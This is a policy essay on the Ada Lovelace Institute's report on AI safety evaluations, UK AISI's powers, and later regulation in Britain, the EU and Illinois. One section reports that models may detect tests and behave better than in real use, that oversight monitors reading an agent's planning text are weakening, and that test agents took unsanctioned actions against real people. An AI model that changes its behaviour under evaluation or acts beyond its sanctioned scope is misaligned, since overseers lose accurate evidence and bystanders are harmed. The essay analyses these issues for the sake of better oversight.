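*Under the radar?* divides the challenges into theoretical, practical and social ones. The theoretical problems are the hardest. Because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, nobody can test all the ways it might fail. Researchers also understand too little about how these models work to say when a test result will apply elsewhere, whereas aircraft engineers have much better theory to draw on. Some effects, such as those on the economy or culture, are too large to reproduce in a laboratory.

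Evaluations take time and money, and developers may release a new model before the results on the old one are ready. One interviewee at a developer said that pressure to release models quickly made it harder to insist on testing. Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safety training, so if a customer fine-tunes a model after a company has tested it, the original result may no longer apply.

Among the social problems with testing, "Under the radar?" particularly emphasises who designs the tests. Twelve interviewees said that evaluators rarely involve the communities a model is most likely to affect. Two added that their clients had never asked about it. One evaluator warned that communities can't keep taking part unless somebody pays for their time, and it was unclear who should. Involving communities is even harder when a test measures a general ability such as cooperation, because the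 ability isn't tied to a particular use and so there is no obvious group to consult.

Interviewees also struggled to say what should follow from a bad result. Even with an agreed measure, it's hard to know how much more dangerous a model is when it scores higher on a test of weapons knowledge. Six doubted that anyone would ever define meaningful tests and safety thresholds, especially outside a narrow use. Three thought it possible with enough research and the right process. One independent evaluator was in both groups, but this may not be a contradiction. That evaluator also recommended copying aviation, where authorities define safety for a particular type of aircraft rather than for aircraft in general. Similarly, someone could think it possible to set a safety threshold for a chatbot that gives benefits advice, but not for the model underneath it.

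Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew were more optimistic than most of their interviewees. They were confident that enough effort and resources could overcome many of the challenges, though they accepted that money alone would not solve the theoretical and social ones. The Oxford Internet Institute team similarly calls the faults in benchmarks fixable. That seems right for vague definitions and missing statistics, which researchers can correct with better methods. It is less convincing for external validity, because a council can't use better statistics to work out how a model will behave in a setting that nobody has tested.

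More effort has also not been enough to keep up with the technology. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the government's testers at the AI Security Institute write that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems. The problems remain more than two years after "Under the radar?", though this doesn't prove that its authors' confidence was misplaced.

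### Models that suspect a test, and tests that cause harm

*Under the radar?* discusses how companies might cheat on evaluations. A developer might train its model on the test questions, or choose the tests and evaluators that suit it. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its vehicles had software used to cheat in emissions tests. It also quotes Yarin Gal, then research director at AISI, who advised evaluators to "always assume your evaluation setting is adversarial". It doesn't discuss the possibility that a model might suspect it is being tested, though its list of evaluations includes tests of whether a model can deceive people or switch off a safety filter.

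A common way to oversee an AI agent is to have another model review its actions and the text in which it plans them. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, judging by the institute's tests of models before release. If the planning text reveals less, evaluators will also find it harder to notice when a model suspects it is being tested.

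A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. This matters most for tests of propensity. If a model writes working malicious code during a test, it has the ability to do so, whatever it suspected. But if it refuses, the evaluator can't be sure that it would also refuse a real customer. That would make the warning about external validity in "Under the radar?" more serious, because a test may differ from real use and the model may react to the difference.

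*Under the radar?* also missed the danger that a test could harm people outside the laboratory. It mentions the strain on red teamers, and one interviewee raised ethical questions about making misinformation tests realistic. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. This appears to be the incident with 19 unsanctioned actions. The agents had internet access because the testers wanted to give them the tools a real attacker would have, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

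AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work, having tightened the agents' internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. The tighter controls protect the public by limiting the damage an agent can do, but they may also make the tests less realistic. An agent with little or no internet access may more easily guess that it is being tested, and evaluators learn less about what it would do with a real attacker's tools.

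## What did he want the UK and its AI Safety Institute to do with evaluations?

A test that can reveal danger but can't prove safety may still be useful to a government, depending on what officials do with the result. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?*, Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew discuss three uses that came up in their interviews. The authors ranked them by how workable they were in 2024:

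1. Exploring risks, to decide which ones need attention or a new policy.
2. Investigating a particular model or company that already worries a regulator.
3. Licensing, where a model must pass certain tests before a company can sell it or release it to the public.

They put licensing last because it depends most on the test being right. Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches eight of the dangerous models but also flags 19 of the 190 acceptable ones. If the regulator only wants to know where to investigate, the test is useful because the regulator can start with 27 models instead of 200. But if the test decides who gets a licence, the regulator will keep 19 acceptable models off the market and approve two dangerous ones. Licensing also gives companies a strong reason to train their models to pass the test.

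Jones explained the ranking on the Lawfare podcast, an American programme on law and security, in the episode *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024). He thought investigations could already work if the regulator had a narrow question, such as whether the May 2024 version of ChatGPT commented differently on CVs when the applicant's name changed. He said "We are definitely not there" about using tests as a safety "stamp of approval". He wanted regulators to tell researchers what they needed to know, wait for suitable tests, and only then consider licensing.

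### Several safeguards that fail in different places

Jones and his co-authors wanted evaluations to be one safeguard among several, because no single test was good enough. They use the "Swiss cheese model", in which each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Their safeguards are binding codes of practice, evaluations of the training data, evaluations of the model, evaluations of each specific use, legal audits, compulsory disclosure of serious failures, and post-market monitoring, which tracks a product after its release.

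If three safeguards each miss a fifth of all faults independently, fewer than one fault in a hundred gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same information from the developer, they may miss the same faults, and the second and third will add little. The paper accepts that this approach works only if the safeguards don't miss the same faults, but it does not explain how a government could check this.

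Monitoring could also improve the tests. On the podcast, Jones said that nobody yet had the records to match a model's test results before release with the harm it caused afterwards. With such records, evaluators could learn which results predict harm.

### What to do now and what to do later

By 2024 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published rules for themselves, often called responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company describes which model abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop training or releasing models until the protections improve. METR, a nonprofit that researches advanced AI, had popularised the idea.

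These policies depend on evaluations, because a company can't stop at a dangerous ability it hasn't detected. One interviewee wanted companies to name the exact tests that would make them pause, and complained that OpenAI's policy lacked clear methods. Another asked how outsiders would know that a company had reached one of its own limits. An independent evaluator thought "responsible scaling" was a corporate idea of safety that would distract governments. *Under the radar?* reports that "many" interviewees thought the real proof would come when a company's own test showed it had to stop, but the footnote lists only one of them.

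In the short term, Jones and his co-authors wanted AISI to work with companies and outside experts on clearer standards for these tests, including specific measures, limits on what a model may be able to do, and the protections a company must have. In the medium term, they wanted the government to set its own red lines and make some tests compulsory. A law would bind every company, so a cautious developer would not lose customers to a careless one. The authors give no dates for either stage and do not say where the red lines should be.

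They also wanted the law to give evaluators access to a company's models and training data, and to information about the company itself. Outside researchers who needed more than the public API often had to rely on personal contacts and the company's goodwill. They also wanted national regulators to have the power to block a release that looked unsafe, because companies rarely slowed down after a bad result. Their example of stronger enforcement was the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a racially biased facial recognition system. The commission made Rite Aid delete the models and data, and banned it from using facial recognition for five years.

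Other recommendations concern who designs and runs the tests. Governments could keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. They could also require public participation in writing the tests and deciding what should follow from the results. The authors warn that it would be exploitative to ask volunteers to help build tests if a bad result then changed nothing.

Jones and his co-authors wanted the government to support certification of third-party evaluators. Jones added on the podcast that a small firm choosing an evaluator couldn't easily tell good work from "snake oil". He thought a trustworthy market was necessary because the government could not pay for every evaluation in the long run. He and his co-authors also asked public funders to support research into why models behave as they do, so that evaluators could rely on more than a model's answers.

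Jones made a similar case to TechCrunch, in an article that The Catalyst reprinted as *Many safety evaluations for AI models have significant limitations*. He said that major laboratories were releasing models faster than they or society could make sure the models were safe, and he suggested tests that consider who will use a model and whom it might affect. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* gives the example of tests designed for healthcare regulators, but quotes Andrew Strait rather than Jones.

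### Does a power to block need a reliable test?

Two months before *Under the radar?* came out, colleagues of Jones took a firmer position in *Safety first?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute blog post of 17 May 2024. They argue that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". They thank Jones for his input and draw on research by Hardalupas and Agnew, among others. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, All Tech Is Human attributes what appears to be the same post to Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle, so the wording is theirs, not his.

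They compared AI with medicines. A drug company has some say in how its product is tested, but the regulator decides whether it can go on sale. AISI had no such power. They wanted AISI and the sectoral regulators to be able to demand access to models and training data, set conditions for release, block dangerous products and remove them from the market. They gave voice-cloning systems as an example, because fraudsters were already using them.

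*Under the radar?* also recommends a power to block releases, although it ranks licensing last. The ranking is about how well the tests worked in 2024, and a power to block doesn't require a fixed test. If an evaluator finds that a chatbot will help anyone clone a stranger's voice, a regulator can block its release using that finding together with complaints or the company's own documents, without a test that can prove other chatbots safe. An unreliable test does more harm when a licence depends on it, because a model that passes gets the licence whatever else the regulator suspects.

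Pre-market approval is harder to reconcile with the report, because the regulator must approve each model before it goes on sale. If tests can't show that a model is safe, the regulator has to base that decision on something else. The Institute's earlier paper *Safe before sale*, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, proposed combining companies' own tests with outside audits and, optionally, supervised trials. This is workable, but the decision would then depend heavily on officials' judgement.

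The two publications also differ on timing. *Safety first?* argued that regulators needed approval powers to make companies develop better tests, while Jones wanted the better tests first. Waiting for better tests avoids giving official approval on weak evidence, but companies have less reason to develop demanding tests while nothing depends on the results. Parliament could resolve this by granting the power to block now and setting any compulsory pass mark later.

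It is unclear whether Jones himself made his case to Parliament. Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, is its known witness. He appeared at a Lords hearing on large language models on 17 October 2023, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), and a UK Parliament transcript records him at another hearing, on AI and human rights.

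### The case for leaving AISI as it was

The AI Safety Institute (2024) describes its tests as preliminary and as "a secondary check". It does not aim to label any system "safe", and it leaves decisions about release to the companies. AISI and Jones therefore agreed about what a test could prove. But AISI has no power to delay a release, even when it finds a serious fault. Jones said on the podcast that companies weren't sure whether they were supposed to change anything after seeing AISI's results.

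Ministers had reasons for starting without new powers. The UK government argued in 2023 that it needed to understand the technology better before it could write good rules. Companies had no clear way to share sensitive information with officials, and competition law limited what they could tell each other, so a trusted public body could act as a go-between. Voluntary testing could also begin without waiting for Parliament. The UK government said that nine leading companies agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to government tests before and after release. The AI Security Institute later reported that it had published results on four large language models and tested several systems before release.

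*Safety first?* is less flattering, citing press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it requested. When AISI did get access, it could usually send questions to a model but not examine the training data. The arrangement sometimes worked, though, as Anthropic shared a new model with AISI before releasing it that June.

Jones understood why companies hesitated. On the podcast, he said that if someone leaked the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, its developer could lose much of the value of its business. He also saw that under voluntary testing, a company that lets AISI test its model may have the model's faults exposed, while a rival whose model has the same faults stays out and looks better. A law that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage but wouldn't prevent leaks.

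*Safety first?* proposes reaching developers outside Britain by making access a condition of doing business in the UK, a country of nearly 70 million people. That gives the UK some influence, but a company could launch elsewhere first, so the paper also calls for the UK to work towards common rules with the US and the EU.

Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. Jones had no reliable total, but mentioned on the podcast that Anthropic had needed a few engineers and a couple of months to set up one existing benchmark. Three engineers earning $400,000 a year each would cost $200,000 over two months, excluding computing. This is little for a developer that spends a billion dollars on training, but a start-up may not be able to afford it. *Under the radar?* acknowledges that the problem could grow if training becomes cheap enough for small organisations. *Safety first?* suggests an industry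 levy to help pay for regulation, which it expects to cost more than £100 million a year, but a levy would not cover a start-up's own testing.

AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that companies can't prepare for them, which Jones thought was a real advantage over tests that companies choose for themselves. But the public then has to trust that AISI is asking sensible questions. *Under the radar?* recommends some secrecy but also says that evaluations should ideally be open to scrutiny. AISI could do both by working like an exam board, publishing what it tests, how it marks the answers and what it found, and keeping only the current questions secret. One interviewee suggested that evaluators announce their plans in advance, which would make a bad result harder to hide.

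### What Britain did next

Interviewees had liked AISI's early work but stressed that it needed protection from political shifts. After AISI was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security. AISI continued some of its social research, and in June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. But it had not gained the right to see models or the power to block them.

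The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised specific AI regulation, but a law has been slow to arrive. In September 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that a consultation on an AI bill would not begin that month and that he could not give a date, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025). In June 2026 a peer was still asking for legislation and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute in support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

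By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit but is not forbidden to train. Copyright law also gives AISI no way to test a model that a company trains abroad and offers to British customers.

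*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's leaders warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems. Burnham responded the next day by calling for international principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposed "Manchester Compact", under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage risk. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered companies independent evaluation by AISI but did not require them to accept it.

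The work on standards resembles Jones's short-term advice. National red lines and compulsory tests may have to wait, because Burnham wants international principles before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Barker (2026) points out in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham will not host the G20 summit in Manchester until November 2027. Even then, an agreement is far from certain. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham asked the same meeting for common rules.

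### Outside evaluators and foreign laws

Some developers have since given outsiders much better access than most evaluators had in 2024. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have similar access to its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI agrees the scope of their work with them and can redact confidential information or ask them to delay publication. The companies still choose the evaluators and set the terms, which is why *Under the radar?* recommended a legal right of access.

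The EU has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers suit investigation, the second use in Jones's ranking, and let the Commission act on its findings without first setting a single test that every model must pass.

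An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Limiting the duty to large developers avoids most of the cost to small ones. How much the audits achieve will depend on what happens after a bad result. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software and found that publishing the results was not enough without penalties for companies that failed to comply.
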